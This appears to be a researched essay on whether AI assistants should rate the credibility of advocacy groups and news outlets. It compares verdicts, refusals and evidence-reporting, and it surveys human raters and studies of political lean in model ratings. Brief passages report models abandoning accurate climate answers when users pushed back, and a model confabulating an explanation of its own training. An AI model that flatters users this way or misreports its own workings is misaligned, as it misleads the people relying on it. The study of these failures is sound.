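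This is one anecdote told by critics, so it can't show how often such answers occur. Claude's explanation of its answer attracted the most attention but is the least informative part. When Menadue questioned it, Claude attributed the answer to training on "vast quantities of Western media and US government framing" and called the bias structural. This isn't evidence about how Anthropic trained Claude, because a model has no record of its training. It generates a plausible explanation from text about AI in its training data and from what the user has told it.

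Models also give in when users push back. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes research in which every model tested abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users challenged them. Claude might well have agreed that it was biased against Israel if a user had pressed it on that instead. Cook warns that Claude's actual answer was not self-reflection, but then cites it as an admission that training favours establishment sources. It is reasonable to ask whether training does this, but answering that requires examining the data or testing the model systematically.

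The case is also a problem for people who want assistants to decline, because Menadue asked for a summary, not a verdict. A rule that only stopped the assistant from answering "Can I trust Albanese?" would not have helped him. It would also have to cover unrequested descriptions of people and groups in answers to other questions.

### Refusals that imply a verdict

Declining doesn't protect a company from accusations of bias either. In *Claude Plays Dumb on Alaska’s Two Sullivans Scheme Before IPO*, on the conservative site NewsBusters, Ruiz (2026) faulted Claude for not answering definitively whether it is dirtier for a Democrat to endorse a Republican or for Democrats to recruit a candidate with the same name as a sitting Republican senator, as they had reportedly done. This too is a single critic's complaint, and it concerned campaign tactics more than credibility, but it shows that people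 can read reluctance as taking sides.

When an assistant vouches for some advocacy groups and declines to judge others, users would sometimes be right to take a refusal as a sign of distrust. Suppose it vouches for 60 groups out of 100 and declines to judge the other 40, of which it considers 30 unreliable and knows too little about 10. A user who gets a refusal can infer a 75% chance that the assistant considers the group unreliable. Users may then distrust the 10 obscure groups as well, and those groups have no stated reasons to dispute.

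To avoid this, the assistant would have to decline to judge any group's credibility, however good or bad its record. It could not call the National Smokers Alliance untrustworthy, but if asked, it could still say that Philip Morris helped create the group.

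## The case for reporting evidence and leaving the verdict to the reader

If an assistant refuses to judge any group, the parent will learn that a road-building firm funds Parents for Safe Streets only if she thinks to ask who funds it. On the third position, an assistant would offer such facts whenever someone asks about the group. It would check the claim, name whoever funds and runs the group, and describe any serious dispute about it, but give no overall verdict. The closest existing examples are AI companies' rules for political answers and a system for adding notes to social media posts. Neither deals specifically with advocacy groups or news outlets.

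### Three answers to one question

Suppose the parent asks, "Can I trust Parents for Safe Streets?" An assistant that gives verdicts might answer:

> I'd call the group an unreliable source on road building, including bypasses. A road-building firm funds it, and its leaflet uses figures from only the best of four years.

An assistant that declines might answer:

> I don't judge whether campaign groups are trustworthy. I can help with the crash figures or answer a specific question about the group.

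An assistant that reports the evidence might answer:

> The leaflet's 40% figure is correct only for the second year after the bypass opened. The town had 50 crashes in the year before the opening, then 44, 30, 45 and 41 in the next four years. The average since the opening is 40 a year, a fall of 20%, and some of that could be chance. The leaflet doesn't mention that a road-building firm funds the group. Residents who oppose a second bypass call the group a front for the firm, while the group says its members set its policy. I found no documents that settle this, and no checks of the group's earlier leaflets.

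If the bypass had changed nothing and crashes happened independently, there would still be about a one in ten chance of the year before it looking at least this bad compared with the four years after. A reader who is told only that the group is unreliable doesn't learn that the 20% fall could be due to chance, and she may go on to trust a rival leaflet that presents it as a proven benefit.

The third answer is also the longest, and the parent may reply, "So should I trust them or not?" The assistant can still advise the parent on how to use the source without rating it. For example, it could suggest looking up other years whenever the group quotes only one year.

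### Claims and speakers

The main argument is that a claim is true or false regardless of who makes it. The town had 30 crashes in the second year whether a road-building firm or a cyclists' group prints the number. A group's track record is useful evidence before anyone checks its claim, but adds very little afterwards. Once the parent has read the crash records, she should be close to 99% sure of the 40% figure, whichever group printed it.

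This weakens part of the case for verdicts. Goldman's novice had to decide whom to believe because she couldn't assess the claims herself. If an assistant can find and average the crash figures in seconds, she less often needs it to judge the group.

Forethought sketches a tool for this, which it calls "provenance tracing". The software would split a document into single claims, follow each one back through its citations, and estimate how reliable each link is, adjusting for conflicts of interest and for sources that only cite each other. It might trace the 40% figure from the leaflet to a press release, then to a consultant's report, and finally to the council's records. Those records also depend on people, such as the police officers who filled in the crash forms. Checking a claim therefore often means relying on someone else who was better placed to know and had less reason to distort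 the answer.

Sometimes there is no better source for a claim than the group itself. Suppose the next leaflet reports that a council engineer privately told the group's chair that the old road was a death trap. Nobody recorded the conversation, and the engineer has since died, so the parent can only decide how far to believe the chair. An assistant could help by pointing out that the group's funder would profit from another bypass, or that the chair's accounts of two earlier meetings matched minutes published later. It could even say how likely the story seems, because that would be a judgement about one statement rather than a verdict on the group.

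The distinction between evidence and verdict is less useful when a group publishes mostly testimony. A human-rights organisation, for example, may rely on interviews with witnesses whom it can't safely name. Readers of its reports mostly need to know whether it interviews people carefully and reports what they say honestly. An assistant that answers that question is in effect judging the organisation's credibility.

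### The companies' published rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for political answers, and these are closer to the third position than to the other two. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude. By default, Claude should lean towards balanced information on political questions and, like most professionals who deal with the public, generally avoid volunteering political opinions. It should also be accurate and comprehensive on sensitive topics, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It would therefore not have to treat a settled crash count as a matter of opinion.

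Askell and colleagues worry that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. They want it to help people weigh evidence and reach their own conclusions. But they don't object to people relying on Claude as they would on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as their trust depends on how reliable Claude is.

The same document rules out staying neutral by giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, which it calls "epistemic cowardice". It also counts selective emphasis that creates a false impression as deception, even if every statement is true. The Parents for Safe Streets leaflet would be deceptive by that standard. Some of this guidance is only a default, however, and a business that builds a product on Claude can switch off balanced perspectives, for instance to offer one-sided material for debate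 practice.

OpenAI (2025) was blunter about refusals in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. It called refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda", on the grounds that refusal implicitly endorses the status quo. It also told models not to withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding of the truth, which seems to cover the road-building firm. Models could explain that a theory or practice had no factual support, but they should not offer "blanket condemnation" or try to persuade the user. In one example, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the approved reply flips an imaginary coin. A coin flip would be a poor way to answer a question about a source, because the evidence is rarely split evenly.

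OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Objectivity remains a strong default (林, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, 2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't guess which one a user would like.

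Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI worries that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by replacing the user's judgement with its own. The model may raise considerations the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. The passage is about users' choices in general, such as whether to send an angry email. Applied to the leaflet, it suggests that an assistant that expects the parent to distrust the group on reflection should show her the reasons and let her decide.

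None of these rules settles whether an assistant should rate an organisation. "Unreliable on bypasses" could be a factual finding, which a comprehensive answer should include, or a political opinion, which the assistant shouldn't volunteer. If the parent asked for that assessment, the assistant can probably give it either way. The rules give less guidance on whether the assistant may add it to an answer about crash figures. This is a hard case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Both companies also concede that their models don't always behave as described.

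### Choosing the facts

Critics of the third position can say that an assistant gives a verdict as soon as it decides which facts to mention. Asked about Parents for Safe Streets, an assistant could accurately report that the 40% figure matches council records and that local parents run the group. Or it could report, just as accurately, that a road-building firm funds the group and that the group's leaflet leaves out three of the four years. Most readers would trust the group after the first answer and distrust it after the second, though neither answer states whether the group is reliable.

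An assistant could limit its discretion by covering the same points, in the same order, for every group: whether its claim is accurate, who funds it, who runs it, what its critics allege and how it responds. This would stop the assistant from mentioning funders only when it is biased against the cause. It would still have to decide which critics to quote and how much space to give funders.

Forethought proposes testing AI systems by listing the claims that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to an answer, then scoring each one against sources. This could catch some of the remaining slant. A reader might wrongly conclude from the first answer above that the group has no commercial backing, and from the second that the 40% figure is invented. An assistant could run this test on a draft and add whichever fact would correct the wrong impression.

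The objection is correct that every answer about a group involves some judgement. The amount still matters, because a group can challenge the omission of a fact more easily than a low rating.

Balance can also mislead when one side has a worse record. Suppose fact-checkers examined 100 statements each from a cyclists' group and a drivers' group, and found that two of the cyclists' statements and 30 of the drivers' were false. An assistant that gives two false statements from each group will make them look equally careless, and it may do well on the even-handedness tests that AI companies run. If it lists all 32, the answer will look like an attack on the drivers.

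The best reply is to report rates rather than examples. A sentence such as "Two of 100 checked statements were false, compared with 30 of 100" applies the same rule to both groups and shows the difference between them. Most readers will draw the obvious conclusion, but the third position doesn't require the evidence to be inconclusive. Readers can also ask how the checkers picked the 200 statements, which matters a great deal if the checkers looked for the drivers' worst ones.

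### Raters the user picks

Users could make some of the remaining judgements themselves by choosing their own raters, much as in Forethought's plan for reliability tracking. A parent might pick a charity monitor, her motoring association and a local newspaper. The assistant would then report what each had found about Parents for Safe Streets, naming each source. She could also set her own weights for accuracy, openness and selection, so that any overall score reflected her priorities rather than the company's.

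This would also reduce the problem of shared errors. But most people would probably never open the settings, so the company's default list would decide what they see. Those who did might pick raters who already agree with them. An assistant could therefore show the chosen rater's finding with the most serious disagreement from another rater, and state which fact or weight they differ on. It shouldn't infer from a user's politics which raters she would like, a kind of guess that OpenAI's rules discourage.

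Choosing raters also does nothing for a group that nobody has rated, which may well include Parents for Safe Streets.

### Notes that opponents agree on

Another way to avoid a single judge is to publish only what people on opposing sides both find useful. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, does this for posts. Users write short notes that add context to a misleading post, other users rate the notes, and a note appears under the post only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. X has published the scoring method. Its core works in four steps:

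1. Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0.
2. The software predicts every rating from a formula: baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant). Nobody enters these numbers or tells the software which party a rater supports. It adjusts them all until the predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible, and people who like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint numbers.
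3. While fitting, the software penalises large numbers, and it penalises helpfulness more heavily than viewpoint or slant. If a shared viewpoint can explain why people liked a note, the note gets little credit for being helpful.
4. The note appears if its helpfulness number passes a threshold, which X originally set at 0.40.

X has since added more models and checks, but these steps show why the method differs from a vote. Suppose someone posts the Parents for Safe Streets leaflet, and 100 people rate two notes about it. Eighty have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have −1. The baseline is 0.2, and all raters are equally generous. The first note calls the group a front for a road-building firm. The second gives the crash figures for all four years.

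| | "Front" note | Crash-figures note |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful to the 80 | 72 (90%) | 56 (70%) |
| Helpful to the 20 | 2 (10%) | 14 (70%) |
| Helpful to all 100 | 74 | 70 |
| Slant | 0.4 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

The "front" note would win a simple vote. But with a baseline of 0.2, the formula produces 0.9 for the larger camp and 0.1 for the smaller one only if the note's helpfulness is 0.3 and its slant is 0.4. The crash-figures note's ratings can be explained without any slant, so its helpfulness is 0.5. These figures leave out the penalty, which would lower them somewhat. The method does not equalise the number of notes on each party's posts, so one party can still receive more.

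An assistant could use the same method for statements about well-known advocacy groups. People would rate sentences such as "a tobacco company helped create this group", and the assistant would prefer those that passed. This would protect groups from a hostile majority, but it could also let a group with loyal supporters keep a true and damaging fact hidden. For example, if 90% of one camp and 20% of the other find an accurate note helpful, it scores 0.35 for helpfulness and isn't shown. Readers might then assume the group has a clean record. A false statement could also pass, because both camps can share a mistake.

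Notes about local groups are harder to assess, because few people would rate a note about one town's bypass, and viewpoint numbers learned from national arguments may not match a dispute between commuters and residents. Forethought suggests training AI classifiers to predict which notes a large consensus would find helpful, taking into account who is likely to read the content given where it appears. Readers' actual reactions would then show whether the predictions were right. Forethought estimates that having an AI write a note for a tweet-length post would cost roughly one to ten cents, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle. But a small town would supply few reactions to test the predictions against, so its readers would mostly be relying on one model's guess about what they would agree on.

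### An undisclosed funder

The third position is hardest to apply when an important fact is missing. Suppose the accounts of Parents for Safe Streets show that one donor provides 80% of its income, but the group won't name the donor. If the assistant reports that the main funder is undisclosed, many readers will assume the worst.

An undisclosed main donor is evidence of industry funding only if industry-funded groups hide their donors more often than other groups do. Suppose industry funds 30 of 100 similar groups, and 24 of those 30 hide their main donor, compared with 14 of the other 70. Then 24 of the 38 secretive groups have industry money, so learning that a group hides its donor should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that industry funds it from 30% to 63%. But if 90% of both kinds of group hide their donors, perhaps because small groups rarely publish such details, the estimate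 should stay at 30%. An assistant that says only that the donor is undisclosed is accurate in both cases, but in the second it will mislead most readers. It should therefore add how common non-disclosure is among similar groups, or admit that it doesn't know.

Rumours make this harder. The residents who oppose a second bypass may say that the road-building firm is the secret donor. If the assistant repeats this, it spreads an accusation that may be false, and the Campact case shows that a company can end up in court over a false statement about who funds a group. Leaving the accusation out could hide the most important fact about Parents for Safe Streets. A reasonable rule is to include an accusation only if the accusers offer evidence readers can inspect, such as a bank record or a shared office address, and to include the group's reply. The assistant has to judge the accusers' evidence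 to apply this rule, so it can't avoid assessing sources even when it declines to rate them.

Without such evidence, the assistant might report that one unnamed donor provides most of the group's money and that the group has declined to identify the donor, so it is impossible to tell whether the donor would profit from a second bypass. A reader who doesn't want to rely on the group can still use the crash records. The chair's story about the engineer is harder to check, and the secrecy is a reason to give it less weight unless groups of this kind normally keep their donors secret. The group can remove that doubt by naming its donor, whereas a low score might leave it unsure what to fix.

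## Whether a fair standard exists: the record of human raters

People rated charities, campaign groups and news outlets long before AI assistants existed. The organisations they rated have complained, sued and occasionally won changes, so there is a record of which standards opponents accept. The Southern Poverty Law Center, Wikipedia's editors and the charity raters all judge advocacy groups, but the figures on how much raters agree cover only news outlets.

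### The Southern Poverty Law Center's list

The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil-rights organisation, became known for suing chapters of the Ku Klux Klan. Since 1990 it has published a yearly count of American hate groups. It defines a hate group as one whose principles, activities or leaders' statements attack or malign a whole class of people, typically for characteristics they can't change. The group need not commit or encourage violence. Among groups that oppose gay rights, the SPLC says it lists those that spread claims scientific authorities have thoroughly discredited and engage in repeated, groundless name-calling, but not those that merely call homosexuality unbiblical.

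Only the test about discredited claims measures credibility. A group could malign immigrants while quoting crime figures correctly. An assistant that calls a group an unreliable source because it is on the SPLC's list has changed the meaning of the rating.

The Southern Poverty Law Center's (SPLC) definition of a hate group leaves it a lot of discretion, because it doesn't specify how many hostile statements are enough or how long a statement counts against a group. According to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, the SPLC said in 2011 that the Dustin Inman Society, which campaigns on immigration, was not a hate group, but listed it as one in 2018. The society may have become more extreme, or the SPLC may have changed its standard. The society sued for defamation and asked for documents on how the SPLC makes these decisions, but the judge denied the request.

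The SPLC has admitted mistakes in related publications. In 2015 it removed the politician Ben Carson from a list of extremists and apologised to him. In 2018 it apologised to Maajid Nawaz, a British campaigner, and his organisation Quilliam for including them in a guide to anti-Muslim extremists, and paid them $3.375 million. Both men were well known, and a small group might find it harder to get a correction.

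### Companies that adopted the list

AmazonSmile let Amazon customers choose charities to receive 0.5% of the cost of eligible purchases, ABA Journal's *11th Circuit rules for Southern Poverty Law Center in defamation suit* explains. The program excluded groups on the Southern Poverty Law Center's list. Coral Ridge Ministries Media, a Christian broadcaster, applied in 2017 and learned that being on the list made it ineligible, according to a U.S. Supreme Court document.

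GuideStar, a database of American nonprofits, went less far in 2017, when it put banners on 46 of its 1.7 million profiles saying that the SPLC considered these organisations hate groups. GuideStar's chief executive, Jacob Harold, said users had asked for the banners, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *GuideStar Adds Hate-Group Warning Labels to 46 Nonprofit Profiles* (2017). GuideStar also directed visitors to the SPLC's website, so it was reporting that group's verdict rather than giving its own.

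This did not satisfy the groups. Jerry Boykin of the Family Research Council, one of the 46, joined 40 other conservative leaders in a letter of protest and called the SPLC "an arm of the left", as The Washington Times (2017) reported. He also pointed to a 2012 shooting at the council's offices, in which a gunman who had found the council on the SPLC's website wounded a guard.

*Nonprofit Tracker to Remove 'Hate Group' Labels on Conservative Groups* (del Guidice, 2017) reports that GuideStar removed the banners in late June 2017 "for the time being" but offered the same information to anyone who asked. This is the distinction drawn in earlier sections between volunteering a rating and providing it on request.

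Harold gave BuzzFeed News two main reasons for dropping the labels (*This website stopped labeling some nonprofits as hate*). People had threatened his staff, and he had begun to doubt some of the labels after meeting leaders of the groups. Some groups had since softened their language, for example, and it was unclear how responsible a group was for reprinting an outsider's hateful statement. Harold wanted the SPLC to publish more of its reasons and explain how a group could get off the list. One employee thought GuideStar had simply given in to intimidation.

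The removal therefore doesn't show that the labels were wrong, but Harold was right to doubt that all 46 were correct. If each label independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all 46 were correct would be about 9%, and a rater would expect to have mislabeled two or three groups.

### What the courts decided

Liberty Counsel, another of the 46, sued GuideStar over its banner. A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2018 and called the designation "an informative statement", as Sandoval (2018) reported in *Federal Court Says GuideStar Was Within Legal Bounds*.

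Coral Ridge sued the SPLC for defamation and Amazon for religious discrimination. A district court dismissed the suit in September 2019, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2021. According to LexBlog's *11th Circuit exclusion of anti-LGBT group from charitable donation program is upheld* (2021), Coral Ridge had not adequately alleged "actual malice", meaning that the SPLC knew its hate group label was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A rater can be wrong without acting with actual malice, so the ruling doesn't establish that Coral Ridge is a hate group. In the Campact case, by contrast, the Hamburg court expected xAI to prove its statement true.

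### The indictment of the SPLC

In April 2026 a federal grand jury indicted the SPLC itself on 11 counts of wire fraud, false statements to a bank and conspiracy to commit money laundering. Prosecutors allege that it secretly paid more than $3 million to informants in extremist groups between 2014 and 2023, and defrauded donors by not telling them. They also allege that the SPLC manufactured extremism through these payments, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Southern Poverty Law Center*.

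The SPLC denies wrongdoing. It says the informants provided critical intelligence, which it regularly passed to law enforcement, and that the Justice Department is punishing a perceived enemy of President Trump (Associated Press, *Southern Poverty Law Centers pleads not guilty in federal fraud case*, 2026). Two former Justice Department prosecutors have called the case "utterly meritless" (Alabama Political Reporter, *Federal judge allows "meritless" case against SPLC to move forward*, 2026).

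On 7 August, Judge Emily Marks refused to dismiss the SPLC's indictment as vindictive, ruling that the group had not produced the evidence such a claim requires. She did not decide whether the charges were true. Later that month, prosecutors added a former SPLC director as a defendant. Marks ordered a joint trial and moved it from 5 October 2026 to 1 February 2027, according to *Judge Rejects Leftist Group's Motion to Sever Its Case From Former CFO* (O'Neil, 2026). O'Neil has written a book attacking the SPLC, but the dates come from the judge's order. Both defendants have pleaded not guilty.

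Even a conviction would be little evidence about whether any listed group deserves its label. It would show that the SPLC had deceived its donors, which is a good reason to give less weight to claims that rest on its word alone. But readers could check a listing that quotes a group's own published statements as easily as before. Anyone who relies on a rater should therefore keep the evidence behind each rating along with the label. An assistant that had stored only the labels would now have to defend or abandon all of them at once, although the listed groups had not changed.

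When several organisations rely on one rater, its errors also look like a consensus. Amazon and GuideStar both used the SPLC's list, and PayPal closed the accounts of dozens of listed groups after the 2017 Charlottesville rally. A donor who saw all three shun the same group might not realise that they were relying on a single judgement. In 2023 an FBI office used the list as a key source for an internal memo on "radical traditionalist Catholics". Those who wrote it knew of the SPLC's political leaning but didn't mention it. The attorney general, Merrick Garland, later said that the FBI shouldn't rely on any single organisation without doing its own work.

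The SPLC now faces similar treatment. Three large managers of donor-advised funds, which people use to give to charity, stopped passing on gifts to it after the indictment, well before any trial.

### Wikipedia's list of sources

Volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia have maintained a public list of frequently debated sources since 2018. They rate each source as generally reliable, marginally reliable, generally unreliable or deprecated. Editors should almost never cite a deprecated source. A separate blacklist blocks links to some sites.

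A rating begins with a debate on a public noticeboard. Editors present examples of a source's errors and corrections, and for important decisions they hold a formal discussion that any editor can join. An experienced editor who has stayed out of the debate then judges where consensus lies, giving more weight to the quality of the arguments than to the number of people on each side. The discussion stays in a public archive, and editors can reopen the question later.

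The list includes several advocacy groups. Editors rate the SPLC and Amnesty International generally reliable, and NGO Monitor, a pro-Israel group that criticises human-rights organisations, generally unreliable. Their most detailed decision concerned the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. About 120 editors debated the ADL's reliability for two months in 2024 and concluded that it was generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but reliable on antisemitism where Israel and Zionism weren't involved. They trusted its database of hate symbols to show that a symbol exists, but not to explain the symbol's history.

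The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations objected. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, replied that it does not intervene in such decisions. The ADL could therefore appeal only to the volunteers who had ruled against it. But rating the ADL separately on each subject was better than giving it one score, since a group that is careful about most subjects can be careless about the dispute that matters most to it.

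Wikipedia has both deprecated and blacklisted the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Deprecation is a judgement of reliability, while the blacklist exists mainly to prevent link abuse. Editors were also worried about their own safety after press reports in January 2025 that Heritage planned to identify anonymous editors. An assistant that treated "blacklisted" as the lowest grade for accuracy would misread the decision to blacklist Heritage.

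Conservatives say the list is biased against them. Editors have also given low ratings to left-wing sites, including Daily Kos and Occupy Democrats, but a few examples on each side can't show whether the list is biased. Critics also complain that most of the editors are anonymous. Readers can at least inspect the editors' arguments, whereas GuideStar could not offer them the arguments behind the SPLC's labels.

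### Charity raters

Charity raters mostly score finances and governance, so they avoid most political arguments. They can still disagree completely about the same organisation. Charity Navigator gave the SPLC four out of four stars and scored it 99 out of 100 for accountability and finance, taking off one point because its website had no donor privacy policy. CharityWatch gave the SPLC an F in February 2023 because it held reserves worth 7.3 years of its budget. CharityWatch fails any charity with reserves worth five years or more.

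The two raters could have graded the SPLC differently without disagreeing about its accounts. CharityWatch thinks a charity with such large reserves shouldn't be asking for more money, and Charity Navigator gave this much less weight. A donor could reasonably side with either. Neither grade measures whether the SPLC's list is accurate, and an assistant shouldn't cite a four-star rating as a reason to believe a group's leaflets.

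People dispute the underlying facts less than the grades. Opposing groups accepted GuideStar's financial data about each other, but not the banners. Harold said organisations across the political spectrum had used GuideStar, and he feared losing that broad use when it began to look partisan.

### News raters

NewsGuard, a company that licenses its ratings to advertisers and AI developers, scores news sites out of 100. Its journalists apply nine tests, and a site gets either all the points for a test or none.

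| NewsGuard's test | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
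| Names its authors and gives details about them | 5 |

NewsGuard asks a site for comment before failing it on any test and publishes its reasons alongside the score. A site can raise its score by changing its practices, for instance by publishing corrections. The SPLC's definition is less clear about what a listed group would have to change to be removed.

Media Bias/Fact Check, a small independent website, rates factual accuracy and political leaning separately, and relies heavily on failed fact-checks to rate accuracy. It also covers some think tanks and advocacy groups. Ad Fontes Media has panels of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts score individual articles for reliability and bias, then averages the results for each outlet. AllSides also uses people from across the spectrum, but rates only political leaning, so its "left," "center" and "right" labels don't indicate how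 accurate an outlet is.

| Rater | What it measures | Who decides | How a rated body can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLC | Hostility to a class of people | Its own staff | Complain or sue |
| Wikipedia | Fitness to cite in an encyclopedia | Volunteer editors | Argue for a new public discussion |
| Charity Navigator | Mostly finances and governance | Staff, using a formula | Correct the data |
| NewsGuard | Nine journalistic practices | Paid journalists | Reply before publication, or change practices |
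| Media Bias/Fact Check | Accuracy and leaning, separately | A small team | Send evidence of an error |

### How far news raters agree

News raters agree fairly well about which outlets are reliable. *Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19 are less likely to spread misinformation compared to other health topics* (Broniatowski, Kerchner and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.81 between NewsGuard's scores and those of Media Bias/Fact Check, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compares six sets of expert ratings, which generally correlated highly, and combines them into one set covering 11,520 websites.

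High agreement across all websites doesn't guarantee agreement on the disputed ones. Everyone rates the news agency Reuters above a site that invents miracle cures, and easy comparisons like this raise the correlation. If an assistant's users ask only about outlets in the middle, whose scores on one rater's scale vary half as much as those of the full set, the standard correction for a narrower range reduces a correlation of 0.81 to about 0.57. Advocacy groups could be even harder to rate, because there are fewer fact-checks to go on.

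Raters can also agree because they share a mistake. Several draw on the same fact-checkers, and most have similar ideas about good journalism. Their agreement is decent evidence that the ratings aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that the ratings are fair to outlets that reject those ideas.

### A Chinese state newspaper and Newsmax

In June 2026 the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, attacked NewsGuard for rating *China Daily*, an English-language newspaper owned by the Chinese state, above several American outlets. Sibarium (2026) pointed out in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* that *China Daily* scored more than twice as high as the conservative channel Newsmax. The maximum score is 100, so Newsmax must have scored below 50.

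However, an outlet with twice another's NewsGuard score isn't necessarily twice as reliable. An outlet that fails the tests on false content, responsible reporting and opinion but passes the other six would score 47.5. One that also fails on corrections and headlines would score 25. The first has nearly double the score, but it still repeatedly publishes falsehoods and can't be trusted on a subject its owner cares about.

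NewsGuard usually answers charges of bias by saying that it applies the same tests to every site, publishes its reasons, and scores some conservative outlets above liberal ones. That defends its consistency, and Wikipedia's editors also rank *China Daily* above Newsmax, calling the first marginally reliable and deprecating the second. But the Free Beacon's criticism has some force against the tests themselves. A state newspaper can label its adverts, name its authors and print mostly accurate stories while leaving out whatever embarrasses the government. Only the test of responsible reporting, worth 18 points, really covers such omissions. For a reader who asks about *China Daily*, it is much more important to know that the Chinese state owns it than to know its total score.

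### Which tests suit advocacy groups

Disclosure of funding is a fair criterion for advocacy groups as well as news outlets, but NewsGuard's weight for it is too low for advocacy groups. A group that hid its main sponsor and met every other criterion would score 92.5 out of 100, so even the National Smokers Alliance might have scored well. A group's sponsor can matter more than all the other criteria, so a rater should report it separately.

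The test should cover major funders rather than ordinary members. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil-rights group, to reveal its members, who faced violence and the loss of their jobs. In 2021 a conservative foundation won a similar case over California's demand for the names of charities' major donors. Groups on both sides have fought in court to keep their supporters' names private, and both might reject a rule that treated all such secrecy as a fault. A road-building firm that pays most of a parents' group's bills has a much weaker claim to anonymity than a parent who gives $20.

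The test of whether a group corrects its errors carries over almost unchanged. A rater can list a group's known errors, then check whether it fixed each one and told its readers. The SPLC's apologies to Carson and Nawaz would count in its favour on this test, though the original errors would count against its accuracy. A lack of corrections proves little about a small group, because perhaps nobody has looked for its errors.

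The tests for false content, deceptive headlines and named leaders also apply to groups. Requiring named authors is less reasonable where a government jails its critics.

Rating a campaign group on whether it separates news from opinion makes little sense, since its purpose is to persuade. A rater could instead ask whether readers can tell the group's findings from its demands. Users may also want to know whether a group is hostile to a class of people, which is the subject of the SPLC's list, but an assistant should address that separately from the group's accuracy.

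Responsible reporting is the hardest test to adapt to advocacy groups. A newspaper should give the people it criticises a chance to reply, but nobody expects a cyclists' group to put the drivers' case. It is still fair to expect a group's figures not to mislead people about its subject. Parents for Safe Streets would fail because its leaflet gave figures for only the best of four years. Cyclists and drivers could both accept that rule without agreeing about bypasses, though they would probably argue over which years to include.

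## Whether models' judgements favour one party

Even if cyclists and drivers agreed on a standard, an assistant could apply it more strictly to one side. Researchers have looked for this unevenness since 2023, mostly by asking models about news outlets and comparing the answers with expert ratings. The studies don't cover think tanks, campaign groups or charities, so the results apply to advocacy groups only by analogy. AI companies have since replaced many of the tested models.

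### Ratings from a name alone

The largest test is Yang and Menczer's *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023). For the 2025 version, they gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites. They asked the models to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if they didn't know the site. They then compared the ratings with the pooled expert scores that Lin and colleagues had compiled.

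The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order, was 0.79 between models but only 0.50 between models and experts. If two models' ratings had only the experts' view of each site in common, they would correlate at only about 0.25 (0.50 × 0.50). The models must therefore share something else, which Yang and Menczer suspect is training text. A match between two assistants' ratings is thus less reassuring than a user might expect.

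To look for a partisan lean, Yang and Menczer used 2,683 sites that an earlier study had scored by how often registered Democrats and Republicans shared them on Twitter. They subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's. Without this step, even a model that copied the experts exactly would have shown a skew, because the experts rated the left-leaning sites higher on average. After the subtraction, seven of the nine models still favoured left-leaning sites. The other two, GPT-4 and o1-mini, had no statistically significant lean.

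It's hard to tell how large the lean was, because Yang and Menczer report it as a t-statistic, which compares a gap with the variation expected from chance but doesn't give its size in rating points. With this many sites, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. If the sites were evenly split and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap of about 0.015 on the 0-to-1 scale would be significant.

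The subtraction also assumes that models and experts use the scale in the same way. Suppose experts give the average left-leaning site 0.7 and the average right-leaning site 0.5. A model that ranks the sites in the same order but exaggerates the differences might give 0.8 and 0.4. It would then appear to favour the left by 0.2, although it had only stretched the scale. If a model instead compressed the scale, a real lean could go undetected.

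Telling the models which political identity to adopt changed their ratings a lot. All nine favoured right-leaning sites when the prompt said they identified as Republicans, and eight favoured left-leaning sites when it said they were Democrats. When they were told they were independents, five had no significant lean and four leaned left, and the ratings were closer to the experts' than when no role was given. A company might therefore reduce a lean with one line of instructions. But an assistant that adopted its user's politics would probably also judge the credibility of sources as the user's side does.

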